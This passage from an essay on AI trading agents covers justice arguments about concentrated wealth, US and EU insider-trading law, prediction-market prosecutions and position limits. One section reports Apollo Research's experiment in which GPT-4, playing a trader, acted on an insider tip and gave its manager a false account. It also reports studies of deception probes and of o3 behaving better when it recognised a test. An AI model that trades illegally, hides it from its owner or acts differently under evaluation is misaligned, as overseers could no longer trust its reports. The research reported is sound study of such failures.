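G. A. Cohen replied in a 1977 essay, *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, that the fans may have agreed to less than Nozick thinks. Each fan considers whether the game is worth 25 cents, but few consider whether they want to live in a society where one man has so much more money, and therefore power, than everyone else. People who never bought a ticket, including children not yet born, have to live in that society too. Nozick argued that these people still have everything they had before. Cohen objected that what someone can do with his money depends on how much other people have. A family with $300,000 may be able to buy a house in its town until a much richer buyer wants all the houses.

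Cohen also considered a stricter principle, under which voluntary trades preserve justice if everyone would still have agreed to them had they known the results. Chamberlain's contract might pass, but most of an agent's purely speculative profits would fail, because the losing side would not have traded had it known the result. The principle seems too strict for ordinary life, since it would also condemn an honest bet between friends. A defender of the agent could reasonably say that people who speculate accept the risk of trading against someone who knows more, but this does not answer Cohen's point about people who never traded.

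Republican theorists, who define freedom as the absence of domination, object to the power itself. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices as he pleases, even if he never does. The slave of a kind master is still unfree. On this view, an agent's wealth is objectionable if workers, suppliers and governments depend on the agent's goodwill, even if it earned the wealth honestly and has used it gently. A rich owner without votes in companies or influence over governments would dominate fewer people, however. Libertarians can also reply that a state strong enough to break up every large fortune may itself dominate its citizens. Pettit answers that law and democratic control can keep a state from acting as it pleases, but those controls would have to hold against the richest owner as well.

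### Thirteen million acceptable trades

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 trades every trading day and its wealth grows 0.30 a year faster than everyone else's. Starting from $10 million, it would need 52 years to reach a tenth of the world's wealth, and would make about 13 million trades in that time. An inspector who checked every trade might find no lie, theft, manipulation or inside information. The trade that took the agent past a tenth could look exactly like one from its first week, because none of the inspector's rules depends on how much the agent already owns.

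Nozick would have no objection, provided the proviso still holds. Cohen and Pettit could accept the inspector's findings and still reject the result. An agent built to respect their objections would need at least one more rule about its total holdings. It might stop growing at a fixed share of wealth or give up its votes, or it might pay out its profits, as Renaissance does for commercial reasons.

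Aquinas also thought trade was lawful if the gain served some further purpose, such as supporting a household or helping the poor. But he condemned seeking gain as an end in itself, because the greed for it "knows no limit and tends to infinity" (New Advent's translation). An agent told to maximise its wealth share is seeking gain as an end in itself.

A limit on the total would also have to count all copies of the agent together. If a hundred companies each ran a copy that stopped at 0.5% of the world's wealth, every copy would stay under a 1% limit, but together they would direct half of that wealth.

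## Texas Gulf Sulphur to Panuwat: the line of insider trading

In Laidlaw v. Organ, the buyer did not have to share news that the seller lacked. American law on share trading keeps much of that freedom. A trader may profit from knowing far more than other people, but he may not trade on inside information in breach of a duty of trust, whether he owes that duty to a company's shareholders or to someone who confided in him. An agent that reasons only from public facts is therefore unlikely to break this law. But a single confidential document among its inputs can make a trade illegal, even if the rest of its research was honest and would have led to the same trade.

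Congress has never written a general definition of insider trading. Judges built the offence mainly from section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under it. Section 10(b) forbids deceptive devices in buying or selling securities. A trader who keeps quiet has told no lie, so the courts have had to explain when silence is deceptive.

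### From equal access to a duty of trust

In November 1963, the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a test hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found very rich copper and zinc ore. It kept the result secret while it bought the surrounding land and some of its managers and geologists bought its shares, which cost about $18 in November. The company announced the find in April 1964, and by the middle of May the shares cost $58. In SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur (1968), the federal appeals court in New York held that anyone with material inside information must either disclose it or refrain from trading. It reasoned that investors on an exchange are entitled to expect roughly equal access to material information.

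The court required insiders to disclose the basic facts but let them keep their educated guesses and expert analysis to themselves. It also said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A 20% chance of a takeover that would raise a share's price by 40% is worth about 8% of that price, so news of it can be material even though the takeover will probably never happen.

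In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected equal access to information as the basis of the offence. Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that handled announcements of takeover bids. According to LexPlug's *Chiarella v. United States*, the documents used false names for the companies, but he deduced the names of the targets and bought their shares. He made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months, and a jury convicted him. The Court reversed the conviction because merely possessing non-public market information does not create a duty to disclose it. Chiarella had no such duty to the sellers because he was a stranger to them and they had placed no trust in him.

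Chiarella deduced the takeover targets' names, as an agent would, but the decision did not establish that trading on such deductions is always lawful. His clues came from documents that the bidders had given his employer in confidence, so he had arguably cheated the bidders. The U.S. Supreme Court left that question open because the jury had not considered it. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented. He would have upheld the conviction because Chiarella had gained his advantage unlawfully rather than through experience, foresight or hard work.

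Dirks v. SEC (1983) dealt with recipients of tips. A former officer of the insurance group Equity Funding told Raymond Dirks, an analyst, that the company had invented much of its business. Dirks investigated and discussed his findings with clients, who sold more than $16 million of its securities before the public learned of the fraud. The SEC censured him, but the Supreme Court sided with Dirks, holding that someone who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider broke it by giving the tip and the recipient knows or should know this. The insider breaks the duty if he expects a personal benefit, which can be money, a favour in return or the pleasure of making a gift to a friend. The former officer wanted to expose a fraud and gained nothing for himself, so neither he nor Dirks had broken a duty.

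### Deceiving the source

James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm. In 1988, the British company Grand Metropolitan hired the firm for a possible bid for Pillsbury, the American food company. O'Hagan did no work on the bid, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million when the bid became public. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, so Chiarella's defence might have protected him.

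In United States v. O'Hagan (1997), the Supreme Court settled a question it had left open in 1980, holding that a person commits fraud if he secretly trades on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Lawyers call this the misappropriation theory. O'Hagan had deceived his firm and its client, who trusted him to use their secrets only for their business. The court accepted that a trader who tells the source he is going to trade does not deceive the source and so does not break section 10(b), although he may break other laws. This result is odd because telling the source does not help the people on the other side of the trade.

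The law is stricter for takeovers by tender offer, in which the bidder offers to buy shares directly from the shareholders, because the SEC does not have to prove that anyone broke a duty. Once a bidder has taken substantial steps towards such an offer, SEC Rule 14e-3 generally forbids trading on non-public information about it that the trader knows, or has reason to know, came from the bidder, the target or someone working for either.

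Prosecutors still bring cases much like O'Hagan's. In November 2026, they charged a document worker at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore with trading ahead of at least five clients' deals. According to Dagens PS's *Cravath-anställd åtalas för insiderhandel i klientaffärer* (2026), he could see the lawyers' document requests in an internal system even when he was not working on them. He allegedly bought 1,242 shares of Forge Global at an average of $26.30 and sold them about a week later at $44.21, after news that Charles Schwab was buying the company.

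### Galleon and the mosaic theory

Under the mosaic theory, an analyst may trade on a conclusion assembled from public facts and immaterial non-public ones. Suppose a retailer's car parks are fuller than last year, a supplier mentions a small extra order, and a shop manager says she has hired two more people. Each fact would matter little to an ordinary investor, but together they might convince an analyst that the retailer will beat its sales forecast. He is then allowed to buy the shares without telling anyone why.

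Raj Rajaratnam, the founder of the hedge fund Galleon, relied on this theory at his trial in 2011. His lawyers argued that Galleon's analysts had done extensive research and that much of the supposed inside information was already in the press. But investigators had recorded his calls. In one from October 2008, he told a colleague that someone on the board of Goldman Sachs had said the bank would lose $2 a share, when analysts were expecting a profit. A month earlier, Rajat Gupta, a Goldman director, had called Rajaratnam within a minute of a board meeting that approved a $5 billion investment from Berkshire Hathaway. Galleon bought Goldman shares just before the market closed.

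The jury convicted Rajaratnam on all 14 counts, and he received an eleven-year sentence. The mosaic theory failed because some of his facts were material on their own, and the people who supplied them had broken their duties. His genuine research didn't help because the trial judge had told the jury that inside information needed to be only one factor in a trade, however small. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013. An SEC rule similarly treats a trade as based on inside information if the trader was aware of the information when trading.

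The theory is more favorable to an agent that draws conclusions from thousands of trivial facts. American courts ask whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important, so a fact that only an unusually capable machine can use may well be immaterial. This could change if ordinary investors came to rely on equally capable machines, because regulators might then argue that a reasonable investor has one too.

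### Europe's wider rule

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, aims to put investors on an equal footing, a principle that the Supreme Court abandoned. It defines inside information as precise, non-public information about a company or financial instrument that would probably have a significant effect on the price. Anyone who has such information, and knows or ought to know that it is inside information, may not trade on it, even if no one broke a duty or received a benefit. Chiarella's purchases would have been illegal under this rule, and the clients who sold after talking to Dirks would have faced a serious risk of liability.

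The regulation nonetheless protects research. Under its preamble, estimates based on publicly available data are not in themselves inside information, and trading on them is not in itself insider dealing. A trader's own decision to buy or sell is not inside information for that trader either. An agent may therefore work out from public sources that a company is in trouble and sell its shares, as it may in the United States.

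A very successful agent might run into an exception. According to the preamble, research may become inside information if the market routinely expects its publication and it helps to set prices, or if it comes from a recognised commentator whose views can move prices. If an agent publishes forecasts every Monday and share prices regularly jump in response, someone who gets the forecasts on Sunday and trades on them could be dealing on inside information, even though the agent used only public data. The agent's owner would also need legal advice before trading ahead of publication.

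### What App Annie promised

Alternative data is data other than company reports and prices, such as satellite images or card payments, that traders use to forecast companies' results. The SEC's first case against a seller of such data was against App Annie, which estimated how often people downloaded mobile apps and how much money the apps made. Companies could use its free analytics tool if they connected it to their app store accounts, which gave App Annie their confidential download and revenue figures. App Annie told the companies that it would combine and anonymize their figures before feeding them into a statistical model.

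According to the SEC's 2021 order, App Annie broke this promise from late 2014 to mid-2018. When the model's estimates were too far off, staff changed them by hand using individual companies' actual figures. This made the estimates more valuable to the hedge funds and other trading firms that paid for subscriptions. App Annie knew these firms were using the estimates to trade, and assured them that it had obtained the data with proper consent and had controls to prevent misuse.

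The fraud therefore lay in what App Annie told both groups. It could lawfully have sold estimates based on combined figures, or even the companies' own numbers if the companies had agreed to that use and the buyers were free to trade on them. App Annie paid $10 million and its co-founder Bertrand Schmitt paid $300,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC didn't charge the trading firms, which had relied on App Annie's assurances. But in 2022 its staff warned investment advisers that some of them did too little to check where their alternative data came from. An agent that buys thousands of data sets has this problem with each one, because it can't tell from the numbers alone what the seller promised the people who supplied them.

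### Panuwat and the related company

Most insider trading involves the shares of the company the information is about, but Matthew Panuwat's case involved a different company. Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned in August 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy his employer. He then bought options that would pay off if shares of another drug company, Incyte, rose soon. He bought them seven minutes after he received the news, according to Akin Gump's *The SEC Wins ‘Shadow Insider Trading’ Trial*. Incyte was not part of the deal, but the purchase of one mid-sized cancer drug company could make investors expect bids for others. Incyte's shares rose about 8% when the deal became public.

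The SEC called this insider trading, and a California jury agreed in April 2024. The trial judge refused Panuwat a new trial and ordered him to pay $321,197.40, the maximum civil penalty, according to Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC's Victory in "Shadow Trading" Case* (2024). The maximum is three times the profit, so his profit was about $107,000. Freshfields' *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC's First Shadow Trading Case* explains that the judge relied on O'Hagan to uphold the verdict. On this view, Panuwat misused Medivation's information, regardless of which company's securities he bought.

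Panuwat appealed, and the federal appeals court for the western states heard the case on 11 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s ‘Shadow Trading’ Case May Hinge on Company Policy Language* (2026) reported that the judges appeared divided. Much of the argument concerned one sentence in Medivation's staff rules, which forbade employees with inside information to trade in the securities of "another publicly traded company" and then gave a list that included competitors, customers and partners. Panuwat argued that the list was complete and that Incyte was not on it, because the two companies made different drugs for different cancers. The trial judge had read the list as examples.

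Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that the judges questioned both sides sharply. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch", while Judge Jacqueline Nguyen suggested that its drafters had known what they were doing. The judges also asked whether Panuwat had a broader duty simply because Medivation had entrusted him with the news, and whether a narrower written policy could override that duty. Akin Gump's lawyers expect that Panuwat can get a new trial at best. As of mid-August, Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* still listed the June hearing as the latest event.

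The decision could matter more to AI agents than to most people. Panuwat needed only one obvious connection between two companies. A good forecaster might infer from the same takeover which suppliers would lose orders, which competitors would attract bids and which banks would earn fees. If the broader duty covers all these trades, one confidential fact could bar an agent from trading in dozens of companies. According to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*, a win for the SEC would expand liability far beyond earlier theories. If Panuwat wins because of the policy's wording, employers could restore much of the restriction by writing clearer policies.

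### Insiders on prediction markets

Prediction markets let people profit from secrets that have nothing to do with shares. By early October 2026, customers had bet more than $260 billion on Kalshi that year, triple the total for 2025, according to KJZZ's *Kalshi taps former FBI agent to fight against money laundering* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these markets in the United States, and its rules come from commodities law.

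Commodities law has always tolerated trading on private knowledge more than securities law has. A grain company may trade wheat futures because it knows how much wheat its own customers have ordered, and futures exist largely to allow such trades. The Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) explains that CFTC Rule 180.1 imposes no general duty to disclose material non-public information. As in O'Hagan, a trader generally breaks the rule only by deceptively obtaining or using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) reports that the CFTC's head of enforcement has called it a "myth" that insider trading is allowed on prediction markets.

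The first prosecution concerned the American capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who helped plan the operation, allegedly bet about $33,034 on Polymarket that events such as Maduro's removal would happen by the end of January. He made about $409,881, more than twelve times his stake, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*. He had signed agreements never to reveal classified information. The CFTC's parallel lawsuit was its first over insider trading in event contracts, Mondo Visione reported. It was also the first to use the "Eddie Murphy rule", which bans trading on misused government information and gets its nickname from the film *Trading Places*.

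On 26 October 2026, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the criminal case against Van Dyke. The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that she ruled the misappropriation theory applies to commodities law, because the relevant wording is an "exact transplant" from securities law. Van Dyke had also argued that his bets were not "swaps", the type of contract the law covers, because they concerned politics and not an economic risk. The judge left that question for the trial, where the answer may depend on whether anyone could have used the contracts to hedge or learned something useful from their prices. Some event contracts may therefore fall outside these rules.

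Other cases involve less dramatic secrets. Prosecutors accuse Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, of using an internal tool to see the company's 2025 search rankings before they came out. He allegedly made about $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market Insider Trading Revisited* (2026). One bet, according to Fortune (2026), was that the musician d4vd would be the year's most searched person, when the market gave this almost no chance. Gabriel Perez, a former White House teleprompter operator, settled with the CFTC after making $107,539.02 from bets on words in the president's speeches. He agreed to give up the profit, pay a $65,000 penalty and stop trading for three years.

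Exchanges can be stricter than the law. Kalshi bars people from trading on an event if they have access to material non-public information about it, or are in a position to get that information. This rule could exclude an AI company whose customers include campaign managers and film studios, even if its trading agent never sees their data.

Very good results can also make an honest agent look suspicious. In September 2026, InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* relayed a Wall Street Journal report about 19 linked Polymarket accounts. They had won 41 of 42 bets on the results of companies audited by KPMG, and the authorities were reportedly preparing to charge a KPMG employee. Even a forecaster with an 80% chance of winning each bet, independently of the others, would do that well only about once in 1,000 attempts. A brilliant agent might still do it, but the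 same accounts did much worse on companies with other auditors, which was stronger evidence of inside information. An honest agent would be wise to record what it read before each trade, so that its owner could show where the forecasts came from.

### A merger inferred from public records

Suppose an agent notices that a manufacturer's private jet has flown four times in two weeks to the town where a smaller rival is headquartered. The manufacturer is also advertising for managers with experience of combining factories, and court filings show that the rival has just settled an old dispute that might have put off a buyer. Before seeing any of this, the agent put the chance of a takeover within three months at 2%. It estimates that the flights are five times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it is not, the advertisements three times as likely, and the settlement four times.

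If the clues are independent, the agent multiplies its odds by 5 × 3 × 4 = 60. The odds of 2 to 98 become 120 to 98, a probability of about 55%. The rival's shares cost $50, and a takeover would raise them to $65. If the current price reflects a 2% chance of a takeover, the shares would be worth about $49.70 without a deal. The agent values them at 0.55 × $65 + 0.45 × $49.70, or about $58, and has an edge of about $8 a share. These estimates would be too high if the clues share an innocent explanation, such as a joint venture.

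The purchase is lawful in both the United States and the European Union. The agent's conclusion is certainly material and nobody else knows it, but it belongs to the agent. The jet's owner told the agent nothing in confidence, and the agent drew its conclusion from records that anyone could have read.

Now suppose a banker working on the deal sends the agent's owner the draft agreement in return for a favour. The chance of a takeover rises to about 95% and the edge to about $14. If the owner knows where the file came from and lets the agent trade, he breaks American law as Dirks interpreted it. The whole trade becomes unlawful even though the agent had found $8 of the edge by itself, just as Galleon's genuine research was no defence.

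The American answer is less certain if there was no corrupt banker and someone instead posted the draft on an obscure public website by mistake. The agent has no duty to anyone and has deceived nobody, so under Chiarella it can probably trade legally. But if the deal is a tender offer, Rule 14e-3 might still apply, because the information came from the people making the offer. Under European law, the answer would depend on whether the posting had made the information public. If it had not, the agent's owner would risk liability as soon as he ought to have realised what the file was.

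An agent that breaks into a computer to get the file is not honest, but the insider trading charge still depends on deception. In SEC v. Dorozhko (2009), a Ukrainian trader allegedly hacked into a server to read a company's poor results a few hours early, and made about $286,000 by trading on them. The appeals court in New York held that a hacker who owes nobody a duty can still commit securities fraud if he lies to gain access, for instance by pretending to be an authorised user. The court doubted that merely exploiting a weakness in a program was deceptive, although this would still be a computer crime.

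In another version, a lawyer asks a chatbot to improve the draft agreement, and the company that runs the chatbot also runs the trading agent. If the company promised to keep prompts confidential but lets the agent read them, it is in much the same position as O'Hagan. The law is unsettled if the company's terms allow it to use prompts to "improve its services". Customers are unlikely to expect this to include trading against them, and regulators look closely at what a company told its users, as they did in App Annie. If the company openly said that it would trade on prompts, there might be no deception under American law. European law would still forbid the trade, because the prompt reveals a precise and unpublished fact.

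Training makes insider trading harder to identify. A company might train its next model on thousands of confidential merger documents. Even if the model couldn't recite any of them, it might become better at spotting mergers without knowing about any particular one. Old documents about completed deals contain little inside information, but using them could still break a promise to customers. If the training data includes deals that are still secret, it may be impossible to tell whether the model remembers a deal or has inferred it.

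Finally, the agent might have scraped the job advertisements from a website whose terms forbid automated copying. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, an appeals court found in 2022 that scraping public pages probably did not violate the federal law against hacking, but a lower court later held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms of use. Breaking a contract isn't deception in itself, and a promise not to copy an advertisement is different from a promise to keep it secret, so the agent's purchase of shares is probably not insider trading. The risk rises if the agent opened accounts under false names to read members-only pages, because such lies count as deception under Dorozhko.

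| What the agent used | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Only public records | Lawful | Lawful |
| A file that a banker leaked for a favour | Unlawful if the trader knew or should have known of the breach | Unlawful if the trader knew or should have known that it was inside information |
| A file posted online by mistake | Probably lawful, except perhaps in a tender offer | Depends on whether the posting made it public |
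| A client's confidential prompt | Unlawful if the company promised secrecy, otherwise unsettled | Unlawful if it reveals the deal |
| Public advertisements scraped against a website's terms | Probably not insider trading, but may break a contract | Probably not insider dealing |

### Whose intent counts

Securities fraud in the United States requires intent, though most courts also accept recklessness. A program cannot be a defendant, so whoever brings the case must prove the state of mind of a person or a company. That is easy if the owner told the agent to look for leaked files, but much harder if the agent finds one among millions of documents, identifies it as leaked and trades on it without telling anyone.

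Present law fits this case badly. Under one SEC rule, a company can defend itself by showing that the individual who made the investment decision did not know the inside information and that the company had reasonable controls to prevent such trades. The SEC wrote the rule with banks in mind, where merger advisers may know a secret that traders do not. If an agent makes the decision, the company could argue that no individual knew the information. The SEC could answer that the defence does not apply because no individual made the decision. A court might instead ask whether the owner was reckless in letting the agent read everything and trade unsupervised.

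Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), a dispute over contracts that trading programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The judges decided whether one side had known of the other's mistake by looking at what its programmer knew. That programmer could foresee what the program would do in a given situation because it followed fixed rules, but the owner of an agent that learns and makes its own plans often can't foresee what the agent will do.

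The recent American cases extend existing duties to new markets without creating separate rules for AI traders. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee, which can only give advice, discussed AI in derivatives markets at its first meeting in August 2026.

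### GPT-4 and the tip

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, put a model in this position in 2023. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, describes the experiment. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 that it was a trader at an investment firm and gave it simulated market tools. A message from its manager warned that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague then tipped it off about an unannounced merger. The model had also been told that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading.

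GPT-4 bought the shares in about three quarters of the runs. When it reported to its manager, it usually attributed the purchase to market trends and left out the tip. It generally kept to this story when the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger. It sometimes wrote in the private reasoning space the researchers had given it that it had to hide the tip. Instructions against insider trading made the behaviour much rarer but did not always prevent it.

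The experiment tested one older model in an invented story designed to put it under pressure, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often a real trading agent would act on a tip. The more lasting finding is that an agent can recognise that a trade is forbidden, make it anyway and give its owner a false explanation. An owner who relied on the agent's reports would not have discovered the offence.

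In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Claudia Biancotti and colleagues asked a range of models to run a failing financial company that could misuse its customers' money. Some models misused it far more readily than others. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues returned to the insider trading scenario, using the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a simple detector on the model's internal activity. It distinguished deceptive answers from honest ones in most cases, but they did not consider it a robust defence.

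In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported that special training had cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a set of tests. Part of the improvement may not carry over to real use, because the trained model more often recognised that it was being tested and behaved better when it did.

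## Silver, Volkswagen and Archegos: limits on large and hidden positions

An agent that reasons only from public facts can obey insider trading law and still break other rules because it has grown large. A trader with a big enough share of a market can dictate prices instead of forecasting them. Regulators therefore cap some positions and make traders report others, and many of these rules apply to honest traders too.

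### A corner in 100 units

Suppose only 100 units of a metal can reach an exchange's warehouse in time for delivery at the end of the month. One trader has bought 80 of them at $10 each. Other traders have sold short and owe buyers 50 units. They can get at most 20 from the remaining owners, so they must either default or buy at least 30 from the first trader at whatever price he asks.

If he asks $50, the 30 units bring in $1,500. If the price then collapses to $6 while he sells his other 50 units, they bring in another $300. He paid $800 for all 80, so he makes $1,000 without having any opinion about what the metal is worth. Traders call this cornering the supply and squeezing the short sellers. Price impact costs most large traders money, but he profits from it because other people have to buy after the price has risen.

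An honest forecaster could end up in this position without planning to. An agent that foresees a strike at the mines might buy 80 units because they are cheap, while traders who don't foresee it keep selling short. American law on manipulation generally requires proof that a trader could move the price, meant to do so, and caused an artificial price. Trading on a correct forecast of the strike is not an offence, but how the agent then uses its position may be. In Cargill v. Hardin (1971), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of manipulation against the grain company Cargill. It had controlled nearly all the wheat available for delivery in Chicago in May 1963, and it demanded a much higher price in the last minutes of trading.

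### The Hunt brothers' silver

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, bought silver from the early 1970s because they expected inflation to destroy the value of paper money. In 1979 they and several Saudi partners bought far more, as bars and as futures, which are contracts to buy at a fixed price on a later date. Most futures traders close their contracts for cash, but the Hunts often demanded the metal. Estimates of the group's holdings at the peak range from about 100 million to 200 million ounces. Silver rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to nearly $50 on 18 January 1980.

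COMEX, the New York exchange where much of this trading took place, changed its rules as the price rose. On 7 January it capped each speculator's futures at 10 million ounces, and on 21 January it stopped most traders from opening new positions. Some members of its board had sold silver short and stood to gain from a fall. The price dropped quickly once hardly anyone could buy. The Hunts had borrowed heavily and could not meet their brokers' demands for more money, and on 27 March silver closed at $10.80. The value of a 100-million-ounce holding had fallen from $5 billion to $1.1 billion in ten weeks. Banks then lent the family's oil company $1.1 billion to keep the damage from spreading.

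The Hunt brothers always said that they had bought silver as protection against inflation. This is partly plausible, since gold rose nearly fourfold over the same period, but silver rose about eightfold. In 1988 a New York jury found that they had conspired to corner the market and awarded more than $130 million to Minpeco, a Peruvian state company that had been short silver.

There was no federal limit on silver positions in 1980. In 2020 the CFTC adopted limits on futures and economically equivalent swaps for 25 commodities, including silver. The federal limit for silver is 3,000 contracts, or 15 million ounces, and applies only in the run-up to delivery, when a squeeze is most likely. The CFTC aims to keep such limits at or below a quarter of the supply it expects to be available for delivery. At other times the exchange sets its own limits or asks traders with large positions to explain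 them. These rules don't limit how much physical silver a trader can own. In the example with 100 units, a trader could still own 80, but he could hold contracts for only 25 more.

The main exemption is for hedging. A company that mines silver or makes photographic film may exceed the limit to protect its business against price changes. An agent that only forecasts prices has no such business to protect. It could buy a mine, but the exemption would then cover only the mine's risks.

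A trader can break a position limit without intending to manipulate prices. In Saberi v. CFTC (2007), a federal appeals court upheld a penalty against a trader in pork-belly futures without requiring proof that he had meant to exceed the limit. An agent with a perfect forecast of a silver shortage must therefore stop at the same number of contracts as a manipulator. Position limits are also much easier to apply to an AI system than the law on manipulation, because nobody has to establish what the system intended.

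The limits would keep a very rich agent out of most of these markets near delivery. At $50 an ounce, 15 million ounces of silver cost $750 million. If the agent could hold $1 billion of each of the 25 commodities, its $25 billion total would be half a per cent of the roughly $5 trillion it would need to own 1% of the world's wealth.

Regulators also watch futures traders whose positions are below the limits. Brokers must report large positions to the CFTC every day, and the CFTC publishes weekly totals for each type of trader without naming anyone. Rivals can see from these totals that speculators as a group hold an unusually large bet on silver, but not who holds it.

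### Porsche's options on Volkswagen

On Sunday, 26 October 2008, Porsche announced that it owned 42.6% of Volkswagen's voting shares and had options on another 31.5%. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20% and was not going to sell. That left roughly 6% of the shares for everyone else. Short sellers, many of whom had expected the price to fall in the financial crisis, had borrowed and sold around 12%.

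The options were cash-settled, so Porsche could collect the gain on the shares but had no right to the shares themselves. German law at the time did not require Porsche to disclose the options. The banks that had sold them needed protection against a rise in the share price, and the usual protection was to buy the shares. This took shares off the market almost as if Porsche had bought them, but short sellers could not see how few were left to buy back.

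Volkswagen's shares had closed at about €211 on the Friday. On Tuesday they reached €1,005, which briefly made Volkswagen the most valuable company in the world. Hedge funds lost many billions of euros. Porsche eased the squeeze on Wednesday by offering to settle options on up to 5% of the shares, and the price roughly halved.

Porsche had denied earlier in 2008 that it planned to raise its Volkswagen stake to 75%. Prosecutors later charged two of its former executives with market manipulation, but a Stuttgart court acquitted both in 2016. The plan failed because Porsche had borrowed more than €10 billion and could not comfortably refinance the debt during the crisis, and it had to let Volkswagen take over its car business. Since 2012, German law has required investors to disclose large cash-settled positions like Porsche's.

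In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it publicly. Since 2024, investors who may want to influence the company have had to do this within five business days, down from ten calendar days. Passive investors can file a shorter form. Cash-settled derivatives usually don't count towards the 5%, though the SEC said in 2023 that they can, for instance if they give the holder a say over how the shares are voted. Managers who control at least $100 million of listed American shares must also publish their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter.

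These rules force an agent to reveal part of its forecast. Suppose it thinks a company worth $20 billion is much too cheap and wants a tenth of the shares. It has to disclose its stake at about half that amount. If other investors respect its judgement and the price rises 7% on the news, the other $1 billion of shares costs $70 million more. The better the agent's record, the more people will copy it and the larger this cost becomes. Other traders can also use the disclosure against the agent. If they know it owns far more shares than it could sell in a week, they can sell before it does if it gets into trouble.

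Investors can ask the SEC for temporary permission to delay disclosure. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had such permission while it built a stake in the insurer Chubb, and Chubb's shares jumped when Berkshire revealed the stake in May 2024.

Disclosing positions after a 45-day delay hardly affects a fund like Medallion, which has usually closed them long before anyone reads the filing. Disclosure matters much more for a forecast that takes years to pay off, because the agent will probably still be buying when the first filing appears. Trades on long-term forecasts can also absorb the most capital, so disclosure most affects the trades that a very rich agent would depend on.

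### Archegos and its banks

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager in New York. It made most of its bets through total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank typically buys shares and passes the gains to its client, who pays a fee and covers any losses. The banks legally owned the shares, so Archegos did not appear in public filings as a large shareholder.

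Each bank also knew only about its own swaps. If eight banks each hold 6% of a company for the same client, each may think it could sell its shares within a few weeks. But together they hold 48%, and they will all want to sell on the same day. According to prosecutors, Archegos's position in the media company ViacomCBS grew to more than half of its freely traded shares. Archegos also lied to several banks about how concentrated its investments were and how quickly it could sell them.

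According to the SEC, Archegos grew from about $1.5 billion of capital and $10 billion of positions in March 2020 to more than $36 billion of capital and $160 billion of positions a year later. Its capital had grown 24-fold, far faster than Medallion's ever did. Much of this growth came from its own purchases, which raised the prices of shares it already owned. The higher prices increased its capital on paper, and it used the extra capital as security for further purchases. An agent that measured its wealth by current market prices could mistake the same loop for forecasting skill, since its forecasts of rising prices would keep coming true as long as it kept buying.

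ViacomCBS's shares had risen from about $37 at the start of 2021 to $100 on 22 March, when the company decided to sell new shares at the high price. By 26 March they had fallen to $48. Archegos held $160 billion of positions on $36 billion of capital, so a fall of 22.5% across the portfolio was enough to wipe it out. It could not meet its banks' demands for more collateral, and the banks sold what they held. They lost more than $10 billion in total, over half of it at Credit Suisse.

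In July 2024 a federal jury in New York convicted Hwang of fraud, market manipulation and racketeering. He was sentenced to 18 years in prison that November, and he appealed. His lawyers argued that he had simply believed in the companies he invested in. Concentrated swaps were not illegal in themselves, and the lies to the banks made the case much easier to prove. An honest agent would not have told those lies. But the law did not require Archegos to disclose its swaps to the public, and even without the lies, its purchases would have raised share prices and given it more capital for further purchases, as long as banks were willing to lend.

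Since November 2021, dealers have had to report swaps on individual shares to central databases. The SEC can use these to add up one client's positions across several banks, while the public sees the trades without the names. The SEC proposed requiring traders to publish very large swap positions, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. A bank therefore still depends mostly on its client to learn about the client's positions at other banks.

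### Jane Street in Mumbai

The Hunts, Porsche and Archegos built up their positions over months, but India's securities regulator, SEBI, accuses Jane Street of moving an index for a few hours at a time. The firm made $4.3 billion in India in just over two years, according to Fortune (2025), and SEBI's interim order of 3 July 2025 impounded about $570 million of this as unlawful gains. The order, which the National Stock Exchange circulated to its members as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), describes trades on 21 days when index options expired.

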